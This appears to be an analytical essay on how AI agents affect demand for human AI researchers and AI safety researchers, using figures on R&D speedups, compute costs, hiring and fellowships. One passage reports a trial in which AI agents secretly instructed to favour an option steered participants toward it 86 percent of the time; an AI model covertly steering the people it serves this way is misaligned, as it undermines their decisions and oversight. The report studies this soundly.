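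METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration and is confident that faster growth in compute does not explain it. On a simple reading, AI alone would have raised the speed of progress to about 1.7 times its earlier level. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning behind the 80 percent figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers.

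Anthropic's own estimate was slightly lower. In August it said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same document, which gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup. METR, Anthropic's outside evaluator, calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The two estimates nearly agree, which makes a doubling more believable than either would alone.

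Staff estimates are weaker evidence. The fourfold figure in the table is the median answer from 130 Anthropic researchers, and the company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and gave the results little weight because the sample was small, the questions were crude and people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

Even an accurate estimate of how much faster people work would not show how much faster AI progresses, because experiments still have to wait for compute. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses in its post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that people would have to work about five times faster for AI progress to double. Anthropic has suggested that the speedup would have to be much larger. One of the main disagreements in this field is how much progress speeds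 up when only the human work does, and the answer also matters for hiring.

Work other than coding also limits progress. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, makes this argument about Anthropic's eightfold increase in code, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and each project still needs as much of their other work as before. Then even free, instant code could at most double the number of projects. If code rose eightfold, either each project uses at least four times as much code as before, or people are producing code for other purposes.

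In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one type of error at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, so nobody would have done the work without Claude. Similarly, FORTRAN cut the effort of programming at General Motors by far more than it cut the cost of a program.

### Two readings of one result

Research judgement means choosing which question to test, designing the test and deciding what the result shows. Two researchers with the same data and technical skill can differ greatly in judgement.

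Suppose the model trained with duplicates in the duplicates experiment solves 40 percent of the problems and the one trained without them solves 44 percent. With 5,000 problems, the choice of problems is very unlikely to explain the gap. One researcher concludes that duplicates are harmful and asks for enough compute to train a model a hundred times larger without them.

A colleague notices that nearly all the duplicates were ordinary web pages. Removing them raised the share of program code in the training text from 10 to 13 percent, so the model may have improved because it was trained on more code. The colleague suggests training a third small model with the duplicates left in and the share of code raised to 13 percent. If it also solves 44 percent, the duplicates were harmless, and the company can get the same gain by adding code. If it solves 40 percent, the first researcher was probably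 right.

An agent could have written the code for all three models. The colleague contributed a second explanation and a way to tell the two apart with little compute, which may have saved the company a large training run.

There is good evidence that people are still better than AI at choosing research goals. Anthropic reported that Claude was far worse than skilled people at this, although it already matched or beat them at carrying out a well-specified experiment. According to Globaia's summary, METR found that AI speeds up research mainly by helping researchers, and that it cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. The researchers METR interviewed did, however, see "signs of life".

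AI models seem to be catching up with researchers at deciding what to do next. Anthropic took 129 moments from research sessions in which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked Claude what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether Claude's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. The best model won 51 percent of the comparisons in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

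Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so a win rate of 64 percent does not mean that Claude has better judgement than researchers. A sensible alternative should usually beat a known mistake, so the earlier score of 51 percent was poor. The improvement over five months is more informative than either score, unless the judge simply preferred the style of newer models.

Agents have also run a whole project. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of them the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute.

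But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the solution did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. With a clear score, agents can make up for weak judgement by trying many ideas and keeping whichever works. The duplicates experiment also had a clear score, but the score could not show why the second model did better.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites research in which AI systems, in some situations, predicted more accurately than human experts which research ideas would work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

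People may also keep the final decision in name while agents increasingly shape it. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, participants' AI agents had secretly been told to favour one option, and participants chose that option 86 percent of the time. If agents write the analysis and recommend the next step, a researcher who approves that step may be exercising little judgement.

### Why lines and tasks do not show how many people a company needs

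The employment formula depends on *k*, the fraction of the old human hours that each unit of work still needs. Neither the share of code that AI writes nor the share of tasks it leads measures *k*. The table below shows invented but plausible hours for one research project.

| Work | Hours before agents | Hours with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question and designing the test | 15 | 15 |
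| Writing the code | 40 | 4 |
| Obtaining compute, running and debugging | 25 | 6 |
| Analysing the results | 10 | 3 |
| Deciding what they show and what to do next | 10 | 10 |
| Checking the agents' work | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 46 |

Here *k* is 0.46, whether the agents write twice as much code as people used to or 45 times as much, as long as checking takes eight hours. If people had to read every line and checking took 40 hours, *k* would be 0.78, even though the agents' share of the code would be the same. The time people spend on checking is therefore one of the most important unknowns, and companies are automating checking too. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code. Anthropic estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chatbot's website.

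Counting tasks has similar problems. The 26 percent of work that Claude leads may once have taken a tenth of researchers' hours or half of them, and people still supervise and correct it. Saving time also changes the job. In the table, choosing, designing and deciding rise from a quarter of the hours to more than half, though nobody spends longer on them. These tasks also limit further savings, because even if agents did all the other work for free and nobody checked it, *k* would still be 0.25.

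Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude sessions spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for human input. This figure suggests people are limiting the pace, but it does not show whether Anthropic would gain more from hiring people or from letting agents decide more for themselves.

It would be more useful to know how researchers divide their time and how companies divide research spending between people and machines. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track both. One could then estimate *k* directly from the time data and labour's share of costs from the spending data. The remaining number in the formula is how many more experiments companies would run if each one cost less.

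## Do cheaper experiments raise or lower demand for human AI researchers?

AI companies hired rapidly through 2026, even as agents took over much of the work of running experiments. But according to published figures, Anthropic's sales grew faster than its staff, so the hiring does not show that cheaper experiments create research jobs. Compute is the largest cost of AI research, so saving researchers' time makes an experiment only a little cheaper. Demand for researchers probably depends more on how much compute companies buy and how long people stay better than AI at research judgement.

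### Three models for a research team

In the programmer model, cheaper experiments have so many new uses that employment grows. In the accounting model, the number of people who run experiments falls while the number who judge them rises. In the drafter model, scientists use the tool to do work they once handed to engineers.

The invented project in the last section took 100 hours before agents and 46 with them. People spent 25 of those 46 hours on judgement and 21 on execution, which here includes checking the agents' work. Suppose a company once needed 100 people to complete 100 projects a year, 25 for judgement and 75 for execution. The number of projects for each model in the table is also invented.

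| | Projects a year | People who judge | People who execute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 100 | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Programmer model | 300 | 138 who do both | | 138 |
| Accounting model | 160 | 40 | 34 | 74 |
| Drafter model | 100 | 46 who do both | 0 | 46 |

Total employment depends only on the number of projects, which has to grow by a factor of about 2.2 to keep all 100 people employed. The models also differ in who does the remaining execution, and that determines which of the 100 keep their jobs.

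Some evidence fits the programmer model. OpenAI reports that in August 2026 experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since it began counting in January 2025. Its compute had also grown significantly, so agents may account for only part of the rise. In the earlier worked example, a compiler added no programming jobs until computers became cheap, and AI research in 2026 looks more like the period when computers were still expensive.

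The accounting model fits companies that employ research engineers or assistants to run the experiments senior researchers design. In *Does AI speed up research?*, an essay by two research assistants, Iyer writes that AI speeds up assistants' work much more than senior researchers' judgement, and moves assistants towards debugging and drawing first conclusions. The essay is opinion, and the two assistants do not appear to work at an AI company. Accounting is also a less comforting precedent than it first seems, because the number of accountants eventually fell too.

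Unlike accountants, who did not need to spend years as bookkeeping clerks, many AI researchers learn judgement by running experiments. Iyer cites Google DeepMind researcher Neel Nanda's view that good research questions come from experience and from learning a lot from each example. Cutting jobs that involve running experiments could therefore cause the same shortage of experienced people that threatens software companies.

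The best evidence for the drafter model is that requests fell during 2026 in an OpenAI help channel where researchers ask other teams for technical support. OpenAI knows of no other channel staffed by people that took over those requests. A researcher who gets an agent to fix a failed run is like an engineer who corrects a drawing without sending it back to the drawing office.

But American engineers could absorb the drafting in a few hours a week, because there were several engineers for every drafter and CAD had made drafting quick. In the table, execution still takes 21 of the 46 hours. Scientists could not fit that into their spare time, so the company would need almost twice as many scientists, even as it stopped employing engineers.

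### Why cheaper labour barely lowers the price

Suppose an experiment costs $100, of which $30 pays for researchers' time and $70 for compute. If agents halve the researchers' time, the cost falls to $85, or by 15 percent. Labs would then need to run twice as many experiments to employ the same number of researchers. A 15 percent price cut will double the number of experiments only if the price elasticity of demand is at least 4.3. Of the three industries whose early demand Bessen estimated, only cars had a higher elasticity.

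The calculation leaves out what the agents cost. If they use $5 of computing per experiment, the price falls by only 10 percent and the elasticity has to be 6.6. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that researchers at the 90th percentile of use ran up more than $7,000 a day in agent costs. Over 250 working days, that exceeds $1.75 million at customers' prices, which is probably more than most of those researchers cost to employ. Running the agents will cost OpenAI less than it charges customers.

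The answer depends heavily on labour's share of research costs, which is uncertain. In ordinary research and development, labour accounts for about 70 percent of spending, according to official American data cited in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). AI companies spend a much smaller share on people. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025 and paid $10.59 billion of it to Microsoft for compute, according to *全网吹爆Noam加盟，但OpenAI的亏损账单又厚了一页* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体. That leaves at most 45 percent for staff.

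EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports that Anthropic's costs in the first half of 2026 included $3.15 billion for personnel and $8.95 billion for compute and infrastructure, so personnel made up 26 percent of the combined amount. These figures cover the whole company, including sales staff and the compute that serves customers, so labour's share of research costs alone could be higher or lower.

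| Case | Labour's share of cost | Elasticity needed if hours halve |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary research and development | 70% | 1.6 |
| OpenAI's research in 2025, at most | 45% | 2.7 |
| The $100 experiment | 30% | 4.3 |
| Anthropic, whole company, first half of 2026 | 26% | 5.0 |

The same tool could lead a biology laboratory that spends mostly on people to employ more researchers and an AI company to employ fewer.

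### When compute is the limit

Even a very high elasticity does not protect researchers' jobs if a company can't get more compute. Suppose it has enough for 1,000 equal experiments a month and each researcher can run two, so it employs 500 researchers. If agents then let each researcher run four, the company needs only 250 researchers, because it still has compute for only 1,000 experiments. In the formula, the quantity of experiments is fixed, so employment falls in the same proportion as hours per experiment.

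AI companies keep buying more compute. When compute is the limit, the number of experiments a company can run is its research compute divided by the compute each experiment uses. Dividing that by the number of experiments each researcher can run gives the number of researchers the company needs. If compute triples and each researcher can run twice as many experiments, the company needs 50 percent more researchers, as long as experiments stay the same size. But experiments have been getting larger along with the models. If each one also needs three times as much compute, the company can run only as many experiments as before and needs half as many researchers.

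An investor quoted in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) puts the company's computing commitments at $637 billion. That is about a hundred times its yearly personnel cost at the rate of early 2026. Customers will use much of that compute, but if even a modest part goes to research, people or AI systems will have to decide how to use it.

### Can people replace compute?

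So far every experiment has needed a fixed amount of compute. How far a company can trade compute for labour depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which companies raise the amount of compute per researcher when researchers become one percent more expensive relative to compute. A common formula for research effort is

effort = [*a* × *C*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − *a*) × *L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

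Here *C* is compute, *L* is labour, and *a* is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. When σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, so plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, so the scarcer one limits the result. With equal weights and a fixed amount of compute, extra labour has the following effect.

| σ | Effort with twice the labour | Effort with ten times the labour |
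|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.5 times | 4.6 times |
| 0.5 | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| close to 0 | no change | no change |

At σ = 0.5, effort can never double, however much labour the company adds.

Suppose agents make every researcher more productive, compute is fixed, and the company values each unit of research effort as much as before. The formula then implies that hiring another researcher becomes more worthwhile only if σ exceeds compute's share of the cost. If compute is 70 percent of the cost, σ has to exceed 0.7. Below that, the existing staff already produce nearly all the ideas the compute can test.

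Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek, using 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024. They compared the compute each company used per employee with the ratio of wages to the price of compute. Their first estimate is 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. Their second is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra compute.

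The two estimates conflict because they measure compute differently. The first uses raw processing power, which became much cheaper relative to wages. Companies responded by using far more of it per employee, as one would expect if compute and labor were substitutes. The second uses the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation got cheaper.

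Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of the compute used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This weakens the second estimate in particular, because training compute then appears on both sides of the equation. It will explain nearly all the variation in compute per employee almost regardless of what companies did, leaving little for prices to explain. The first estimate has a different problem. If raw compute were the right measure, adding the size of the largest models to the calculation should not have changed the answer, but it changed it completely.

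Better statistics on the same data would not settle the matter. When Whitfill and Wu varied the years, companies, compute price and method, the first approach gave values from 0.89 to 2.77, all above the 0.7 threshold, and the second gave values from −0.77 to 0.13, all below it. The staff counts also include people who are not researchers, and the data end before agents were doing much research. The studies economists cite most on this question therefore leave open whether cheaper experiments raise or lower demand for researchers.

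### Finding experiments that need less compute

People who believe labour can replace compute argue that a good researcher learns more from each experiment. Careful design avoids runs that would have shown nothing, and a small test can often predict the result of a large one, as in the duplicates example. If companies lower the cost of this thinking, they argue, researchers can think this carefully before every expensive run.

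Whitfill and Wu express this with a multiplier for how far researchers can trust small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, the compute for one large experiment is enough to run a thousand small ones. But a company gets this gain only once. To keep replacing compute with labour as models grow, researchers have to keep getting better at predicting large results from small tests. More efficient algorithms do not help, because they reduce the compute an experiment needs and make the largest models larger in the same proportion.

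The argument is strongest for questions like the effect of duplicates, where small and large models probably respond alike, and weakest for behaviour that appears only in large models. Even where it holds, it shows that careful thought can save compute, but not that a person has to do the thinking. An agent that designs compute-saving experiments would reduce the need for both compute and researchers.

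### What AI companies did

The two companies with the clearest figures grew quickly. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* gives their numbers for 2023, when agents wrote almost none of their code.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 85 | 375 |
| Late 2023 | 300 | 770 |
| End of 2024 | about 940 | |
| March 2026 | | 4,500 |
| September 2026 | 5,300 | |
| Plan for end of 2026 | | 8,000 |

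OpenAI's 2026 figures come from Republic World's *OpenAI to Nearly Double Workforce To 8,000 By End-2026* (2026), which carries a Reuters account of a Financial Times story. OpenAI planned to hire mostly for product development, research and sales.

Coding agents did not cause immediate job losses at Anthropic, which makes them. Its staff grew 5.6 times in the 21 months in which Claude came to write most of the company's code. But revenue in the first half of 2026 was also about fourteen times what it had been a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in the year to September 2026, close to the $7.2 million that Fried gives for the chip maker Nvidia. At $1.4 million per employee, the company would have needed about 25,000 people to earn the same revenue.

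These totals include salespeople, lawyers and customer support, so they are little help in measuring demand for researchers. The only figures on research hiring are weak. 钛媒体 cites unnamed industry data showing that research posts fell from 23 percent of OpenAI's hiring in 2021 to 4.4 percent in 2024, as the company turned towards products. OpenAI may still have hired as many researchers in 2024 as in 2021, because it was growing fast enough that it could have hired 5.2 times as many people overall, which would offset the smaller share. The shift also began before agents could run experiments, so agents did not cause most of it.

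Job advertisements suggest that demand for engineers has lasted. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends* (2026), an unofficial record of the company's job board, lists 749 open posts on 21 August 2026, and five of the ten oldest are for software engineers. An advertisement that has been open for two years is probably a general call for good applicants rather than an unfilled vacancy, so the list shows only that OpenAI still wants software engineers.

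Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, reports an average cost of more than $100,000 per employee per month, or more than $1.2 million a year, across the whole company and including shares. Total personnel cost rose by about $2.6 billion between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and EconoTimes puts the rise in share-based pay at $1.9 billion, nearly three-quarters of the increase. The value of those shares depends on what investors expect of the company, so the whole sum is not simply the price of scarce research skill.

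Demand for a few top researchers is clearer. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion for a technology licence in a deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, the design behind most language models. In June 2026 he left to lead architecture research at OpenAI, according to 钛媒体. Companies evidently believe that one person's judgement can be worth more than a large amount of compute. The accounting model would predict this for the people with the best judgement, but these two cases don't show how many ordinary researchers companies want.

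There is even less evidence on beginners, and none of these figures separates junior from senior research posts. Iyer and a co-author say that the number of research assistants around them "might be slightly falling". By contrast, arachnemag reports that IBM is tripling its entry-level hiring and expects new coders to spend more time with clients and on new products. Neither is about AI research. The closest evidence is still the fall in jobs for young software developers, since research teams hire many people with the same skills.

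### Where the analogy with compilers is weakest

A FORTRAN compiler translated `Y = A*X + B` whether or not a straight line suited the data, and later versions did the same. Programmers could therefore move up to deciding what to compute, and that work remained theirs. An AI agent can fit the line, detect that the data curve, and try another equation. In Anthropic's tests of research decisions, Claude's suggestions improved within five months, which shows that agents are already starting to do the work that researchers would move up to.

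The companies intend this to continue. Kahn describes OpenAI's planned automated researcher as a system that could set its own research questions. According to Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to rivals if the plan fails. These plans may not succeed, and both companies have reasons to impress investors. Still, their aim differs from that of compiler makers in 1957, who were not trying to replace the people who decided which programs to write.

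New tasks also protect jobs less, for the same reason. As computers spread, firms needed people to analyse systems, run databases and test software, and compilers could do none of this. AI research has also produced new tasks, such as directing groups of agents and checking their results, but agents can often do these too, as Anthropic's automated code reviewer shows. The agents that make experiments cheaper could therefore do most of the extra work that results.

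The other difference is speed. American drafting jobs began to fall steeply only 25 years after firms could buy complete CAD systems, so many drafters could finish their careers first. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites METR's finding that the length of software and research tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans, has doubled every four to seven months. If the trend held, someone starting a five-year doctorate to become an AI researcher would finish after eight to fifteen more doublings.

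Fast change hurts workers most when demand responds slowly, but AI companies find uses for experiments quickly because they run them for themselves and do not have to persuade millions of customers to buy them. Speed therefore makes the outcome harder to predict and leaves people less time to adapt, but does not by itself determine whether demand for researchers grows or declines.

### The case for growth

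A research project consists of many tasks, all of them necessary. If AI does some of them almost for free, the remaining tasks limit progress, and the people who can do them become more valuable. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, models AI research this way. In the model, AI can do a certain share of the tasks and only people can do the rest. The two kinds of task are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61.

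The next table applies the model to OpenAI's August ratio of 3.1 days of agent work per human day. It assumes that an agent's day is equal to a researcher's, which is generous to the agents. The table sets research output per extra person to 1 for a company without agents.

| Share of research tasks AI can do | Output from one extra researcher | Output from agents doing one more researcher's work |
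|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 76% or more | 1.0 | 1.0 |

When AI can do half the tasks, an extra researcher adds twice as much as before agents existed. A company in that position would want to hire more researchers and pay them well. Hiring at AI companies in 2026 is consistent with the upper rows of the table.

The remaining human tasks may also last. Iyer describes a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR that compares research to picking apples. A robot easily clears the low branches but can't reach the high ones, so sending it round twice brings in few more apples. In March 2026 agents could improve the most advanced algorithms by about as much as a week of skilled work would, but running an agent twice did not produce two weeks' worth of improvement. Each new improvement also tends to take more effort than the last, because researchers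 have used up the easy ones. A company that wants to keep progressing at the same rate then needs more research every year.

Buying more compute could also raise demand for human researchers. If companies buy several times more of it, and people remain better than AI at deciding which large runs are worth the money, bad decisions will become more expensive. Spending another $1 million a year on a person who prevents one mistaken run a year could easily pay for itself.

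### The case for decline

The last row of the same table leads to the opposite conclusion. Once AI can do about three-quarters of the tasks, people are no longer the bottleneck. Researchers go back to doing tasks that agents can also do, and an extra researcher adds as much as an equal amount of agent work. The company will then hire a person only if they cost less than the agents. Average pay at Anthropic is above $1.2 million, so few people would.

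The threshold rises as companies run more agents, because each person has more agent work to guide. At OpenAI's November figure of 5.7 days of agent work per human day, the threshold is 85 percent. A researcher's value rises and then falls, as employment did in cloth and steel. Running more agents delays the fall, but it comes sooner as agents become more capable. A company that is still hiring may be only a few model generations from the peak.

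The model leaves out the compute that experiments use, and including it strengthens the case that demand for researchers will decline. Researchers are a minority of the cost, so cheaper labour barely increases the number of experiments. If compute and labour are complements, the extra ideas can't be tested until more chips are available. OpenAI expects compute to become more important as other bottlenecks diminish. A company short of compute might reasonably spend its next million dollars on chips rather than on a researcher whose experiments would have to wait for them.

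Some of the hiring also depends on sales growth that cannot continue at the same rate. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, which was remarkable but still a slowdown. If sales growth slows further while agents improve, companies could meet their needs by not replacing researchers who leave. Keypunch operators and young developers lost ground this way, without many dismissals.

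### What would separate the two cases

Total head count cannot distinguish them yet, because it can rise in both cases while companies buy more compute and sell more AI. Hours of human judgement per project would be a more useful measure. Suppose a company goes from 100 projects a year to 300. If people still spend 25 hours choosing, designing and interpreting each one, the number of people the company needs for judgement rises from 25 to 75. If they spend five hours, it needs 15, ten fewer than when it ran 100 projects.

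The hours could fall merely because busy researchers approve agents' suggestions without thinking. A company could check by letting agents choose some projects and people choose others, then comparing how often each group of projects leads to an improvement the company adopts. If the agents' choices do as well, the case that demand for human researchers will decline is much stronger, whatever has happened to hiring so far.

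OpenAI may soon provide a cruder test. Its revenue growth has reportedly stalled (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*) in a year when it planned to add 3,500 people. If it keeps hiring researchers anyway, it probably needs their judgement. If it stops hiring them but keeps buying research compute, agents are more likely to be doing the extra research.

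## Is demand for safety researchers different?

Safety researchers work on making AI systems behave as intended and on detecting when they do not. AI companies, charitable funders and governments set budgets for this work, and hardly anyone buys individual results. The number of people the field employs therefore depends on the size of those budgets and on how funders split them between people and compute.

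### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose a funder has $1 million a year, and each project costs $50,000 for people and $50,000 for compute. Agents then halve the human hours each project needs, at no cost. The funder could keep compute per project the same, or keep spending half the budget on people.

| | Projects | Spending on people | Compute per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 10 | $500,000 | $50,000 |
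| Same compute per project | 13 | $333,000 | $50,000 |
| Same split of the money | 20 | $500,000 | $25,000 |

If the funder keeps compute per project the same, it gets a third more research from a third fewer people. If it keeps the same split between salaries and compute, everyone keeps their job, but each project gets half the compute, which will be too little for some questions.

A fixed budget means a price elasticity of demand of exactly 1, because when projects get cheaper, funders buy just enough more of them to keep spending constant. Saving labour then cannot add jobs while compute takes part of the budget, unless funders also move money from compute to people.

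Training programmes show how some of the money is divided between people and compute. MATS (2026), a non-profit that trains AI safety researchers, offered its autumn fellows a stipend of $5,000 a month and $8,000 a month for compute, so 38 percent went to the fellow. Anthropic offered its safety fellows $3,850 a week, or about $16,700 a month, and about $15,000 a month for compute, so the fellow's share was 53 percent. Neither figure includes the mentors' time. If agents halved the hours each project needed and its compute stayed the same, a fixed budget would support 38 percent fewer people at MATS's split and 32 percent fewer at Anthropic's.

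Charitable budgets can grow, but few people are available to spend them. Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of posts and documents on hiring, cites an estimate that 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year for AI safety. They often leave promising projects unfunded for lack of time. Żurek thinks Coefficient Giving probably provides well over half of the charitable money. Żurek also expected Anthropic's stock market flotation to bring in more money than the field was ready to manage.

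### Laws that require audits

A law can make companies buy a service whatever it costs, as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act did with accounting. In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits start in January 2028. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and neither auditor nor developer may have a financial interest in the other. The campaign group Transparency Coalition expects AI auditors to act like financial accounting firms.

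The law will probably create fewer research jobs than the comparison suggests. MeriTalk reports that it covers only developers above a $500 million threshold. If ten companies qualified and each audit employed 20 people all year, that would create 200 jobs. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that auditors will check whether companies follow their own published safety plans, so much of the work may be closer to compliance than to research. According to PYMNTS, the technology industry group TechNet objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without national standards. If so, auditors may need research judgement, or they may only check paperwork.

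Cheaper tools also affect required audits differently from research paid for out of a fixed budget. A company that must buy one audit a year will not buy two just because the price has halved. If agents halve the hours an audit takes, the 200 jobs become 100, unless auditors or regulators start to expect more thorough tests. Companies could also pay for audits out of the money they now spend on their own safety research.

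A legal duty to test the models themselves would create more work for researchers. In July 2026 state senators in Massachusetts approved a provision under which outside evaluators would have to check whether the most advanced models could cause a catastrophe. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, writes that the provision will lapse unless both chambers agree on a final bill by 5 January. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would set national standards for independent audits, according to Ripon Advance, and CBS News reports that OpenAI supports it. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that such oversight begins too late unless companies keep records as they work and the verification is truly independent. Keeping those records would mostly add work inside the companies, and AI agents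 could do much of it.

### How many people work on AI safety

The best available count of people working on AI safety is rough, but it suggests that the field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 and about 500 on other safety work, such as policy and advocacy. The same author's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. The author listed organisations and made an intuitive guess at the headcount of each after looking at its staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications.

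The number of technical staff doubled in three years, or grew about 26 percent a year. The curve the author fitted to the data gives 21 percent. The first figure may be too high, because the later list includes organisations the earlier one missed. The second is probably too low, because the curve assumes that each organisation has had its current number of staff since it was founded, which overstates the size of the field in earlier years.

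The count probably misses many people at the large companies. It includes only 85 technical safety staff at three of them: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. According to Mentat's summary of a March 2026 column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), those three companies and xAI had about 373 full-time safety staff, or 3.4 percent of their workforce, with about 200 of them at OpenAI. Replacing the 85 with 373 would raise the technical total from about 600 to nearly 900. Mentat points out that the companies may not all define safety work the same way.

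### Many beginners, few supervisors

Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, about twice as many as worked in the whole field in 2025. She also reports that many of these programmes accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. Both figures come from her own research, which she had not yet published. The share of applicants who get into at least one programme can be higher, because people can apply to several. Someone who applied to ten programmes with an independent 3 percent chance at each would have a 26 percent chance of at least one offer, although in practice the same people are often accepted or rejected everywhere.

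According to MATS's published record, which Żurek cites, 80 percent of alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which covers more than 600 alumni of several programmes, finds a similar share, but it includes only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and they are probably more likely to have stayed in the field. For 80 percent of 2,000 new fellows to find such work, the field would need 1,600 more jobs, which is more than it had in total in 2025. Unless the field grows faster than it ever has on record, many of them will have to do something else or take another fellowship.

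Few advertised jobs are open to beginners. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) collected 69 open posts directly from the hiring systems of eight safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6 percent, about four posts, were open to people early in their careers, meaning the title said so or the advertisement asked for two years' experience or less. Another 46 percent had explicitly senior titles, though these included managers as well as researchers. The sample leaves out organisations without a public feed and jobs filled through personal contacts.

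Senior researchers are scarce. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders, who said that organisations could not take on more beginners because they had too few people able to supervise them. Quality suffers when a supervisor guides too many people, so employers choose people who need little help. The report summarises impressions and has no statistics. MATS also has an interest in the subject, since it trains the people these organisations hire.

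Training can take a lot of supervision. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports about 120 fellows and 100 mentors per cohort. At that ratio, training 2,000 to 2,500 fellows a year would require 550 to 700 mentors even if each took part in three cohorts a year, which is about as many people as the 2025 count found in all of technical safety research. Other programmes must therefore assign more fellows to each mentor or give fellows less attention.

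Agents make this shortage matter more because they need supervision too. A senior researcher with a spare afternoon can spend it teaching a beginner or checking the work of several agents. The managers MATS interviewed expected demand for junior technical staff who mainly run experiments to fall within two to five years. When interviewed, though, most still wanted people who could quickly carry out experiments on an existing research plan.

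### The case against paying people to run experiments

Africa (2026) thinks the change will come sooner. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, a note dated 14 March 2026, predicts that running experiments will be almost fully automated within 6 to 12 months for most work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. It concludes that funders should stop paying mainly for running experiments.

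Africa divides research into four kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Example | Expected automation |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | running a standard test on a new model | nearly complete in 6–12 months |
| Open-ended technical work | designing a test for a new kind of behaviour | progress, but slower |
| Formalisation | defining "deceptive" precisely enough to test for it | about twice as productive with AI help, no leap within 18 months |
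| Strategic judgement | deciding which risks the field should study | last |

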